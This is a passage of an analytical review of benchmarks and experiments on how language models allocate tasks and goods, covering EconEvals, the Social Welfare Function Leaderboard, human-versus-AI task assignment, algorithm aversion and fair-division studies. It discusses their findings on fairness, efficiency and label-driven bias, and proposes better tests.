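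How much a model reasons before it answers may also affect how fairly it allocates work. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) also has models allocate tasks to members of a group, and measures the fairness of the result and the return it brings. Forcing the models to give shorter answers lowered fairness and raised returns across the models. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 with no length limit to 0.45 with the tightest limit. The reasoning settings in EconEvals differ between providers, so if the same effect occurs there, some of the difference between a Gemini model and a Claude model, for example, could come from their settings. Running one model at several settings would show how large the effect is.

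*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* also describes the models as generally utilitarian, meaning that they favour the total benefit. Most models in EconEvals did the reverse. The tests use different tasks and measures, so it isn't clear what explains the difference. One possible cause is the instruction to minimise pay differences, which every model in EconEvals received. One test with one prompt is not enough to conclude that language models put equality first.

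The same study found another problem that could distort a measured preference. Some capable models, including GPT-5, gave more weight to group members' initial labels than to their later performance, and assigned tasks to members with prestigious labels and mediocre returns. An observer could mistake this for indifference to efficiency when the model had misjudged who was good at the work. EconEvals is less exposed to this problem because its workers have neutral names such as W1 and W2, so the model has only their results to judge them by.

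The February 2026 version of EconEvals also reports a link between litmus scores and measured political slant. The comparison uses one average per provider and covers very few providers, so the link could be due to chance. Two random rankings of three companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would match exactly one time in six. A real link would still be plausible, since attitudes to income equality are a large part of what divides left from right.

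Models from the same company also differ widely, which averages don't show. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69, more than twice the 0.33 that its Gemini 1.5 Pro scored in the 2025 results, though that lower score is hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored well above it. Establishing a link between political slant and litmus score would require both measures for each model, ideally with several models per company, to show whether a company's more left-leaning models also allocate more equally.

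Fish and colleagues similarly noted in June 2025 that the more patient of their three models also set more collusive prices, closer to what a cartel would charge. They acknowledged that three models give limited statistical power, and the same caution applies to a handful of company averages.

The slant comparison is still the closest EconEvals comes to comparing what models say with how they allocate work, but even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether any particular model acts on its stated preference.

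### The question nobody has asked

EconEvals records a model's choices but not its stated preferences, so a litmus score alone can't show a value-action gap. No published study seems to have recorded a model's stated fairness preference and then had the same model allocate work over many rounds.

Research on dividing goods may stand in for the missing answers. Han and colleagues found that most models, especially those with advanced reasoning, called envy-free divisions fair more often than people did. If workers care only about pay, an envy-free payroll is one where everyone earns the same, so this judgement would predict litmus scores near 0, which most models have. But a recipient can call a division fair without being willing to give up 30% of a company's revenue for it.

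It would be fairly easy to have the models in EconEvals choose between pairs of totals, using the rows of the table of revenues and pay gaps as answer options and calculating the totals separately for each instance. A score of 0.01 would clearly conflict with a model's answer if it had picked the row with 96,000 in revenue, but would be consistent with picking the row with 72,000.

The model would have to answer as a manager with orders to pursue both goals, because that is its position when it assigns the jobs. A researcher could also ask what it would choose with no orders. If the two answers differed, a mismatch between the no-orders answer and the allocations might only show that the model was following what it took to be the company's wishes. The questions and the assignments should also use the same reasoning settings.

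The researcher would paraphrase the question and shuffle the options as usual, and should collect the main answers in separate chats, because a model that answers during a run may copy its answer into the notes. In a second group of runs, the researcher could ask the question at the start of the first period. The difference in litmus scores between the two groups would show how much stating a preference changes the allocation.

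Eighteen runs per model would be enough to detect a large gap. For a model with a reliability of 0.80, they would reveal a difference of half the scale but not one of 0.05. For a model like Claude 4.1 Opus, it would be more informative to ask about its fairness preference before every run and see whether the answer predicts which extreme that run reaches.

### Whether the models' notes could serve instead

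The model already writes notes in the same role and with the same information as when it assigns the jobs. If it writes in period after period that revenue comes first while the score stays near 0, its words don't match its actions. Checking for this mismatch requires no additional data.

However, the notes have serious weaknesses as a replacement for a stated preference. A note such as "balance both goals" fits almost any score because it doesn't specify a balance. Many notes may contain only plans for the next assignment. The notes also help cause the assignments they would be used to predict. The model reads them in later chats and may follow them as instructions, so agreement between the notes and the assignments could mean only that the model can carry out a written plan.

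In another EconEvals task, a model buys equipment on a budget and has to discover by trial and error which purchases work best. According to the March 2025 slides, o3-mini tried far too few options, although it was explicitly prompted to explore extensively. It wrote in its notes that its first few attempts had already found the best result, but its final score was only 18%. The notes were wrong about the task, but they helped explain the model's behaviour, since a model that believes it has found the best option has no reason to keep looking.

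Notes about pay could be useful in the same limited way. Someone who hasn't seen the assignments could read only the notes from the first period, before there is any history to describe, and estimate the litmus score of the whole run. If those estimates were accurate, the notes would contain information about how the model would trade revenue against equal pay. A researcher could then rewrite the priority stated in the notes, change nothing else and continue the run. If the assignments stayed the same, the stated priority probably did not determine them.

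## Experiments in choosing who gets a job, including human and AI workers

In EconEvals every worker gets a job in every period, and the manager decides only how large it is. The choice is harsher when several candidates compete for one job, because those who miss out get nothing. Some experiments of this kind include AI candidates, which raises the question, absent in the case of Ana and Ben, of whether a worker with no use for wages has any claim to a fair share of the work.

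### Twelve candidates for every task

The benchmark in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* has a model play the mayor of a small town, who assigns tasks one at a time to twelve members. The members are smaller language models of unequal ability, and the tasks are factual questions and mathematics problems. The member chosen for a task earns a commission whether or not its answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the mayor can pass the task to another member. After every assignment the mayor sees how many tasks each member has had, how well each has done and how unequal the distribution is. There are 63 scenarios of 50 tasks, and each scenario lasts about 100 assignments.

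Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If there are n members, member j has received xⱼ tasks, and the average is m, then

Gini = (sum of |xⱼ − xₖ| over all j and k) / (2n²m)

When some members share the work equally and the rest get none, fairness equals the proportion of members who get work. If three of the twelve share all the work equally, fairness is 0.25.

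Efficiency, or return on investment, is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost of producing them. The overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency. The table compares five of the 20 models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Fairness | Equivalent number of members sharing equally | Return | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 7.1 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
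| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 7.6 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 5.4 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 7.4 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 5.0 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 9.8 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 11.5 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the members with the highest returns so far | 0.250 | 3.0 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Of the 20 models ranked in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, DeepSeek-V3-0324 came first and GPT-5-High came last. On Arena, a popular ranking of chat ability, they were 25th and 2nd. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* concludes that chat ability is a poor guide to skill at allocating welfare, but it is doubtful that its score measures that skill. The score is meant to penalise allocators that sacrifice one of two goals for the other. Yet the rule that concentrates work on a few members and the rule that spreads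 it almost evenly both beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them.

The score also doesn't work as a measure of revealed preference. Kimi-K2 and Hunyuan-TurboS have nearly the same score, although Kimi-K2 spread the work much more widely and Hunyuan-TurboS got a much higher return. Learning what a model prefers requires looking at the two components separately.

All 20 models spread the work less evenly than random choice did. Inability can't explain this, since a mayor could equalise the work by naming the members in turn. The inequality didn't bring high returns either, as the best return among the models was 69, a little over half that of the concentrating rule. Grok 4 did worse on both fairness and return than the rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks, so no weighting of the two goals can justify its allocations. The number of tasks it gave each member correlated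 at 0.88 with the members' initial test scores but only 0.26 with their actual returns, so it seems to have chosen members by their test scores rather than their performance.

That might have been a sensible way to get correct answers. The mayor is prompted to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", but the benchmark defines efficiency as return on computing cost. A mayor trying to get as many right answers as possible at the first attempt would favour large, accurate members, which tend to cost more, and so would get a low return.

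The benchmark measures only choices, and it treats fairness as an equal number of paid tasks, with no allowance for merit or need. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* calls the models utilitarian because they fell so far short of that equality, but its prompt could also explain the result. The prompt introduces the townspeople with a table of scores on well-known tests for language models, and describes one of the tests as measuring a model's ability to follow formatting instructions. The mayor could easily infer that the townspeople are software. A model that cared a great deal about equal pay for people would have no obvious reason to equalise commissions among programs. This could partly explain why the results differ so much from those of EconEvals, where nothing suggests that the workers are software.

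### Threats, rewards and shorter answers

The same study added a few sentences to the prompt for ten of the models, the five with the highest scores and the five with the lowest. One version promised a reward for an equal distribution, and another threatened a penalty for inequality. Each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, equivalent to about one more member sharing the work equally. Returns fell by 7.3 points with the reward and 6.3 with the penalty. Appealing to social norms raised fairness by only 0.03, and presenting fairness as a value in itself raised it by 0.02.

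Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the threat. Its fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70, and its return fell from 72 to 53.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* treats these shifts as susceptibility to social influence. But a threat to penalise inequality also shows the mayor what the people in charge want, so a model that responds to it may simply be following an instruction. The moral appeals barely altered the allocations, and this result is more informative because the appeals come closer to changing what the model values without changing its orders.

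The main text of the paper overstates how consistently limiting the length of the mayor's answers lowered fairness and raised returns. The appendix gives results for nine models. If its "fairness" column holds Gini coefficients, as the values suggest, fairness fell in eight of the nine between the unlimited answers and the shortest ones, but returns rose in only five and fell in four. Hunyuan-TurboS's Gini coefficient rose from 0.55 to 0.74 while its return dropped from 69 to 47. If the model had become more utilitarian, the extra inequality should have raised its return, so the short answers probably just made its decisions worse.

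### The better worker or the one who would enjoy it

When a person and an AI system compete for a task, only the person can enjoy doing it. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked people and 21 models from seven families to play a manager assigning a series of special projects. Each project could go to an AI system or to an employee, who would do it instead of their usual work.

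The manager sees two numbers for each project. The first is the employee's expected accuracy minus the AI system's, from −35 to 35. The second is how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 for much less to 100 for much more. For each of the 315 combinations, the researchers collected 40 answers from people and 40 from each model. They preregistered both human experiments, fixing their hypotheses and their rules for excluding participants before collecting the data.

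The instructions remove some selfish reasons for managers to care about employees' enjoyment. Managers learn that the accuracy figure already includes any effect of enjoyment on effort, so keeping employees happy doesn't improve the work further. They also learn that each project involves a different, randomly chosen employee, so they have little reason to worry about an unhappy one quitting. A manager who still gives weight to enjoyment is probably doing it for the employee's sake.

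To measure that weight, Collins and colleagues fitted this formula to the choices:

probability of choosing the employee = σ(a + b × accuracy difference + c × enjoyment)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and a measures a general leaning towards people or AI. The ratio b / c is the exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points that offset one point of accuracy. When it is high, enjoyment counts for little relative to accuracy.

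In the first experiment, which didn't mention how important the projects were, the exchange rate for the 200 participants was 3.46. If the AI system was 10 points more accurate, the employee had to enjoy the project about 35 points more than their usual work to make up for it. Dislike counted for more than enjoyment, with a rate of 3.01 for projects the employee would enjoy less than their usual work and 4.05 for those they would enjoy more.

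Most models also gave enjoyment some weight. Thirteen of the 21 had exchange rates between accuracy and enjoyment that differed significantly from the human one. Eight gave enjoyment less weight than people did, with rates from about 4 to 25, and five gave it more. GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate worker and made small allowances for enjoyment. Eighteen models weighted enjoyment and dislike differently, but six of them gave more weight to enjoyment, whereas people gave more to dislike.

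### What happens when the stakes are known

A second experiment labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes for the organisation. The 600 participants adjusted moderately to the stakes. To offset 10 points of accuracy, they required about 30 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 40 at medium and 61 at high.

Like people, the models gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were higher, but most of them shifted much further. From low to high stakes, the exchange rate rose by about 3 for people and by a median of 18 for the models. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave it less. Eleven had a high-stakes exchange rate above 20, which means enjoyment can't outweigh any difference in accuracy in this experiment. Accuracy differences come in steps of five, so offsetting even the smallest would take more than 100 points of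 enjoyment, and the scale stops at 100. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never chose the less accurate worker at high stakes when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

The amount of text that models generated while reasoning fits this pattern. Among the ten models for which Collins and colleagues could count it, all generated more when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted, but nine generated less overall at high stakes than at low stakes, as would be expected if they were following a rule of always picking the more accurate worker, which takes little reasoning.

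Choices that vary with the stakes are hard to compare with a general stated preference. Suppose a model says that managers should care whether employees enjoy their work. Its low-stakes choices would match that statement and its high-stakes choices would seem to contradict it, but the model may have meant the statement only for ordinary projects. Collins and colleagues recorded the models' choices without asking for their general views, so the study can't show a value-action gap. A fair test would have to ask something like "On a high-stakes project, how much extra enjoyment would justify losing 10 points of accuracy?" Dividing the answer by 10 gives the model's stated exchange rate between enjoyment and accuracy.

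The standard here is consideration for the employee's welfare rather than equality between workers, because each decision involves only one person and the AI system is assumed not to mind losing the project. Whether this standard conflicts with efficiency depends on what counts as efficiency. A manager who gives a project to a less accurate employee who would enjoy it sacrifices some efficiency if only accuracy counts, but may be maximising the total benefit if the employee's enjoyment counts too.

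### Trusting the expert and betting on the algorithm

A model might also prefer a worker simply for being human or for being an AI. People often distrust an algorithm's predictions even when it outperforms a human, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested whether language models share this tendency, and found a gap between the models' statements and their choices.

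To measure stated trust, researchers asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100. The ratings covered 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease, driving a truck and recommending music, and the prompt included no information about how well either performed. Every model rated the human higher on average. The difference ranged from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for one of the Llama 3 models, and five of the eight rated the human significantly higher on all 27 tasks.

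Bo and colleagues used six of the tasks to test the model's choices. They showed the model ten past cases, each with the human's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and what actually happened. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human and the algorithm were each the more accurate one in half of the trials. The model then had to bet an imaginary $100 on which would get the next prediction right.

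The models favoured the algorithm on all six tasks, although a manager who read the evidence correctly would have bet on the human half of the time. They chose the algorithm in about 70% of trials for predicting students' performance and whether offenders would reoffend. Their preference was weakest on heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials, chose the cardiologist in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

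Bo and colleagues tested one smaller and one larger model from each family. Their regression results convert into approximate probabilities of betting on the stronger predictor in a typical task. The table also includes a second set of six models, which they tested in January 2026.

| Models | When the human is stronger | When the algorithm is stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
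| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

When the algorithm performed worse than the human, the smaller 2024 models still bet on it about two times in three. The larger models usually recognised when the human was stronger, but they were much better at recognising when the algorithm was. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B showed no consistent bias, and Llama 3.1 8B bet more or less at random.

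To compare the models' ratings with their bets, Bo and colleagues divided the probability that a model rates the human higher by the probability that it bets on the human. The ratio was above 1 for all eight models, ranging from 1.29 for Claude 3 Sonnet to 8.52 for Claude 3 Haiku, with a median of 2.62. Six of the eight preferred the human in their ratings and the algorithm in their bets.

### How much of the gap is real

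It is consistent to trust cardiologists in general and bet against one who has been wrong half the time. Some difference between the ratings and the bets is reasonable, because the ratings were made without any evidence while the bets were made with plenty.

The smaller models' choices are harder to justify in the trials where the human was stronger. They mostly bet on the algorithm, even though their stated trust and the evidence both favored the human. Poor arithmetic alone wouldn't explain this, because it should cause errors in both directions. Bo and colleagues checked this on two of the tasks by calling both predictors algorithms and giving them neutral names. With one exception, which they attribute to chance, the models showed no consistent preference for either. The words "human" and "algorithm", or the job titles that went with them, must have caused most of the preference for the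 algorithm.

A difference in wording may account for part of the gap. The rating question compares a named expert, such as a journalist or a pilot, with just "an algorithm". The betting prompt begins "We've built an algorithm", which suggests a tool made for the purpose. When Bo and colleagues changed the rating question to describe an expert algorithm, such as an autonomous driving algorithm, the models' preference for the human shrank but remained significant in every model. Describing it as an LLM agent increased the preference. The models' preference therefore depends on which kind of software is named, and a model's stated trust in "AI" may not carry over to "algorithms".

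The 2026 models, from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families, gave quite different ratings. Only GPT-5 showed a significant average difference in trust, and it favoured the algorithm. All six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance predicts, even though the average difference was close to zero. This can happen if a model often rates the algorithm slightly higher and occasionally rates the human much higher. The newer models still rated human experts higher on subjective tasks.

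With the 2026 models the ratio fell below 1, so they were less likely to rate the human higher than to bet on the human. Bo and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the original effect. But these models nearly always bet on the stronger predictor, and the experiment made the human stronger in half of the trials, so they bet on the human about 48% of the time. Almost any model that could read the evidence would have done the same. The reversed ratio therefore mainly shows that the models' stated trust had shifted towards algorithms. Testing whether their choices still favour humans or algorithms would require harder cases, such as predictors with accuracies of 70% and 65%, or two with identical records.

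Trust is also partly a belief about who will be right, and a model's belief can change without its values changing. A mismatch between a model's stated trust and its choices is therefore a weaker example of a value-action gap than endorsing equal pay and then allocating work unequally.

The models did not treat humans and algorithms equally. When a human who is right nine times out of ten loses the bet to an algorithm that is right five times out of ten, the human loses because of a label. This breaks two principles described earlier, reward by contribution and the version of equal opportunity that applies one rule to everyone. In a real workplace, the human would lose a job, while the algorithm would gain nothing.

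### Labels among human workers

Labels can also matter when all the candidates are people. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) examines language models that choose members for software teams and assign their tasks. The candidates' pronouns and countries influenced which tasks they got, even after the analysis accounted for other factors that might explain the effects. The pronoun differences persisted even when the profiles showed the candidates' expertise.

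*Once Upon a Team* measures choices. Fairness here means non-discrimination, so two candidates with the same qualifications should get the same work whatever their pronouns or nationality. The measures of equality in EconEvals and the Social Welfare Function benchmark could miss a violation of this standard. If a model gave every member of a team ten tasks but reserved the design work for people from certain countries, the Gini coefficient would be 0 and the fairness score a perfect 1. If every task paid the same, a measure of the pay gap would miss the problem too. Swapping only the pronouns or countries between two profiles would show whether those details changed who got which tasks.

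## Fair-division experiments: what models judge fair and what they allocate

Economists mostly study fair allocation using goods rather than jobs. In a fair-division problem, a planner divides indivisible items, such as heirlooms, among people who value them differently. Three studies have given language models problems like this, two with the model as the planner and one with the model as a recipient. The models that divided goods mostly favoured efficiency, which seems to conflict with EconEvals, where nearly all the models favoured equal pay when assigning jobs.

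### How far goods resemble jobs

Assigning a job that pays by its size is a lot like allocating a good that can't be split. The planner has to choose who gets it and may have to accept a lower total for a more even result. Goods also make a cleaner test because the prompt can list what each item is worth to each person, whereas a manager in EconEvals first has to work out who is productive.

The comparison fails if the job is a burden. If Ana and Ben earned a fixed $60 a day, neither would want the large job, and whoever got it more often would envy the other. A planner can throw away a good that nobody much wants, but if it left the job undone, the firm would lose the output. Hosseini and Khanna caution that people may see fairness differently for goods and for chores, and none of the three studies tested chores.

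Goods and jobs also differ in who gains from efficiency. A good's value is what it is worth to its recipient, so the same numbers measure efficiency and fairness, and the recipients get the entire total. Equalising the value each recipient gets can therefore leave all of them with less. A job's pay is fixed, but its output varies with the worker and goes to the firm. Equalising Ana and Ben's pay therefore reduces the firm's output without reducing the workers' total pay.

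### One division in detail

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems and people's answers to them from a 2007 questionnaire by the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. They posed each problem 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the prompt, they asked for the division the model considered fairest, allowed it to leave goods unused, and told it that no answer was correct or incorrect.

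In one problem, three people value four goods as follows.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

People proposed these four divisions most often.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Person 3 gets | Value to each | Total | Share of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
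| D | A and B | C | 45, 45, 45 | 135 | 32.6% |
| A | B and C | D | 48, 60, 52 | 160 | 28.1% |
| A | C | D | 48, 40, 52 | 140 | 18.4% |
| A | B | C and D | 48, 20, 97 | 165 | 7.9% |

The first division is perfectly equal, but the second gives everyone more. People proposed the first slightly more often than the second, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. GPT-4o and Claude most often proposed the second division (43% and 57% of their answers), which is envy-free, Pareto-optimal and best for the worst-off person. Llama proposed the last division in 69% of its answers, which has the highest total but leaves person 2 with only 20. Gemini's most common answer, at 29%, was the third division, which discards good B.

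Hosseini and Khanna treat such differences from people as a lack of alignment. GPT-4o and Claude are hard to fault in this problem, since the equal division leaves everyone with less. Llama's answer is harder to defend because it raised the total value by 5 points over the second division but gave 40 fewer points to person 2.

Over all ten problems, the percentage of answers that met each standard was as follows.

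| | Pareto-optimal | Highest total | Envy-free | Maximin | Most equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 45.8 | 12.4 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 24.3 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.1 | 17.0 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.0 | 36.2 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7 | 16.8 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 7.9 |

Gemini was the only model to produce fewer Pareto-optimal divisions than people, and it didn't produce more equal ones instead. About 28% of its answers met none of the standards, roughly twice the rate of people and the other models, so it probably just divided the goods badly.

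The models rarely proposed an equal division even when it wasted nothing, so avoiding waste does not fully explain their choices. According to Hosseini and Khanna, the most equal division was also Pareto-optimal in only one of the ten problems. In that problem, the planner had three goods and 5 units of money to hand out, and could give each person a value of exactly 45 without waste. About 55% of people proposed this division, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none from the other two models.

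### Composing a division and choosing one

Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models a menu of four or five finished divisions and asked which was the fairest. On the problem with four goods, GPT-4o and Claude now picked the equal division more than 80% of the time. GPT-4o picked it more than 60% of the time in each of the five problems. Gemini and Llama picked it in fewer than 2% of their answers, and in every problem Gemini most often chose a division with the highest total.

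Another menu contained only unequal divisions, with a difference between best-off and worst-off that ranged from 20 to 72. GPT-4o chose the smallest difference 89% of the time and Claude 73%, while Gemini chose the largest 93% of the time and Llama 73%. The division with the smallest difference threw away a good worth 3, and the next division differed only in giving that good to the best-off recipient. GPT-4o therefore usually chose to waste the good rather than let the difference grow from 20 to 23. If the models saw the divisions in order of inequality, as the paper prints them, a habit of picking the first or last option could explain some of these results.

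GPT-4o and Claude selected as fairest a division that they almost never composed themselves. This is a real mismatch between judgement and action, because the model, its role, the problem and the request for the fairest division were the same in both tasks.

The likely cause is that equal divisions are hard to find. With four goods, three people and the option of leaving goods unused, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible divisions. Apart from leaving everything unused, only one of them gives everybody the same. The models' explanations describe handing out goods one by one to people who value them highly, which often produces an envy-free division or the highest total but rarely an equal one. When given a menu of divisions, the models only have to compare a few results.

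Results with explicit goals support this explanation. Hosseini and Khanna told the models to produce perfect equality in four problems and the highest total in four, with three problems appearing in both sets. GPT-4o achieved equality in 17% of its answers on average, Claude in 5%, and Llama and Gemini in 2% or less. Claude reached the highest total in 95% of its answers, and GPT-4o, the weakest model on this goal, did so in 48%. Telling a model that it "cares" about a standard, which researchers call giving it a persona, worked about as well as stating the goal. GPT-4o again averaged about 17% for equality.

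The low rates of equal divisions are weak evidence about what GPT-4o and Claude prefer, because a model that can't produce an equal division when instructed to may fail to produce one unprompted for the same reason. The rates are better evidence about Gemini and Llama, which also passed over equal divisions when choosing from a menu that included them.

### When freedom from envy costs some of the total

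A pattern found in only ten small problems could be coincidental. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) used tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and fifteen goods. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to allocate all the goods "fairly", without defining the word.

Full envy-freeness is often impossible with indivisible goods, so the experiments focused on a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good. It allows you to envy another person as long as the envy would disappear if you ignored one item in their pile. The score for a division is the largest number α, up to 1, for which everyone values their own pile at least α times as much as any other pile with one good removed. If your pile is worth 30 to you, and mine would be worth 60 to you without the item you like best, the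 score is at most 0.5.

| | Average score for envy-freeness up to one good | Average share of the highest possible total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

Maximum Nash welfare is a standard algorithm that picks the division with the highest product of everyone's values. The product is small if anyone gets almost nothing, so the algorithm protects people who would otherwise get very little. Its divisions always met the envy standard, but achieved 6 to 8 percentage points less of the total value than the models' divisions. The models' divisions were slightly more efficient and much less fair.

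Cookson and colleagues also varied how sharply the two goals conflict. If one person values every good more than everyone else does, the highest total requires giving that person everything. As the researchers widened the differences between people's overall valuations, the algorithm gave up more of the total to keep its division fair, while the models kept the total high and their envy scores fell. When there were as many goods as people, the models were more likely to give each person the same number of goods, even if that was inefficient.

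The models' difficulty in finding fair divisions explains only part of this. When Cookson and colleagues defined the envy standard and told the models to meet it, scores improved but still fell as the conflict increased. When they stated the same condition as a purely mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or allocating goods, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores no longer fell, though Claude's did. At least two of the models could therefore meet the condition better than they did when the prompt described people and goods. Cookson and colleagues conclude that users who want a particular standard should give the model the formula and leave out the word "fairness".

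The answer format may have exaggerated the preference for efficiency. The models had to return only a list of who would get each good, without any reasoning. Hosseini and Khanna found that a similar format made several models more likely to give each good to whoever valued it most, which produces the highest total value. They suspect that the format turns the task into finding the best recipient for each good. However, letting people take turns picking their favourite remaining good would have been equally simple, and it always satisfies the envy standard.

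Describing the task as giving machines to teams in a company, instead of objects to people, made little difference. The models made fairer allocations in 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that divides goods for its users, than in the random ones. The real problems are mostly smaller, and each person's valuations add up to the same total, but the models also did better on them than on random problems with equal totals.

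### Judging one's own share

Han and colleagues asked seven models the same questions about pirate treasure that 150 people had answered, and collected about 1,500 answers from each model. The table shows how often each model judged its share fair, either by calling it acceptable or by declining to swap.

With four pirates, a proportional share is worth at least a quarter of the treasure. The maximin share is the value a pirate could guarantee by dividing the treasure into four piles and receiving the worst one. All the shares in the maximin share column were worth less than a quarter. In the last column, the pirate envied someone, but removing one item from that person's pile would end the envy.

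| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share only | Envy-free up to one good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 39% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 64% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 7% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 53% | 10% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 4% |

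Most of the models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did, and accepted all weaker kinds of share less often. People's acceptance rate fell gradually as the shares got weaker, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra almost never accepted the two weakest kinds. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Phi-4 saw only their own pile, they accepted every proportional share and almost none worth less than a quarter, as if they were applying a fixed cutoff.

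DeepSeek-70B is an exception, with rates close to people's. Gemma-3-27B is stricter than people but shows no particular preference for envy-free shares. It rejected most proportional shares, and accepted just 12% of them when shown only its own pile.

A strict threshold like this differs from a preference for equality. When they saw only their own pile, Phi-4 and both Gemini models accepted every pile worth at least half the treasure to the pirate, although three other pirates had to share the rest. The others might have valued the remainder highly, so accepting wasn't necessarily greedy, but an egalitarian would at least hesitate. In a version about people who had won a prize, telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was generous cut its acceptance of such piles from 100% to 37%.

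The swaps show the same pattern. When a swap would help only the pirate who proposed it, people made it 72% of the time, while Phi-4, GPT-5.6-Terra and both Gemini models made it at least 97% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 made it only 35% of the time. People sometimes made swaps that helped another pirate and left them worse off (17%), but six of the seven models never did.

### Do strict judgements contradict efficient allocations?

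None of the seven models in the pirate study was a planner in the other two studies, which used older models as planners. Together, the studies therefore can't show that the same models set strict standards of fairness and then allocate for efficiency.

The change of role would be a problem even with the same models. Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a nearly identical version of the four-goods problem in which the planner was also one of the recipients. Claude usually gave person 2 two goods worth a total of 60 when it was an outsider, but when it was person 2, it took only the good worth 40 and threw the other away in 88% of its answers. In other cases, the same models favoured themselves. People's answers hardly changed with the role.

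The two findings also conflict less than they seem to, because an envy-free division can be efficient. The second division in the worked problem is envy-free and Pareto-optimal, and its total is only 5 below the maximum. Claude composed envy-free divisions more often than people did, which fits the pirates' strong approval of such divisions.

The conflict is sharper in the random problems. A score of 17% or 36% for envy-freeness up to one good means that somebody received a pile that most of the pirate models would have rejected. If a model made such a division and then, playing that recipient, called the share unacceptable, its judgement would conflict with its allocation. This would be weaker evidence than a planner rejecting its own plan.

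### Why goods and jobs gave different results

Differences in model generation can't explain why EconEvals and Cookson and colleagues got conflicting results, because both tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though perhaps in different versions. In the 2025 EconEvals results, all three models leaned towards equal pay, and GPT-4o and Claude did so with high competency scores. Newer models might divide goods differently.

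The wording of the task is a more likely explanation. The EconEvals prompt tells the model to minimise pay differences, while the models dividing goods were only told to be fair. Hosseini and Khanna showed that even one word can matter. When they asked for a division that was "acceptable by all" or "most desirable", or for just "an allocation", all the models defaulted to the highest total. To test this explanation on jobs, a researcher could tell the models in EconEvals to assign the work "fairly" and leave out both goals. If pay then became much less equal, naming equality as a goal would account for much of the difference.

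GPT-4o's 17% success rate with goods shows that naming equality isn't enough. Equality also has to be achievable, and repetition makes it easier to achieve. Ana and Ben can't earn the same on a single day, whoever gets the large job, but over ten days the manager can equalize their earnings by alternating. A manager in EconEvals can keep giving the larger jobs to whoever has earned less and correct earlier mistakes, whereas someone dividing a handful of goods once has to find the right combination among hundreds or more.

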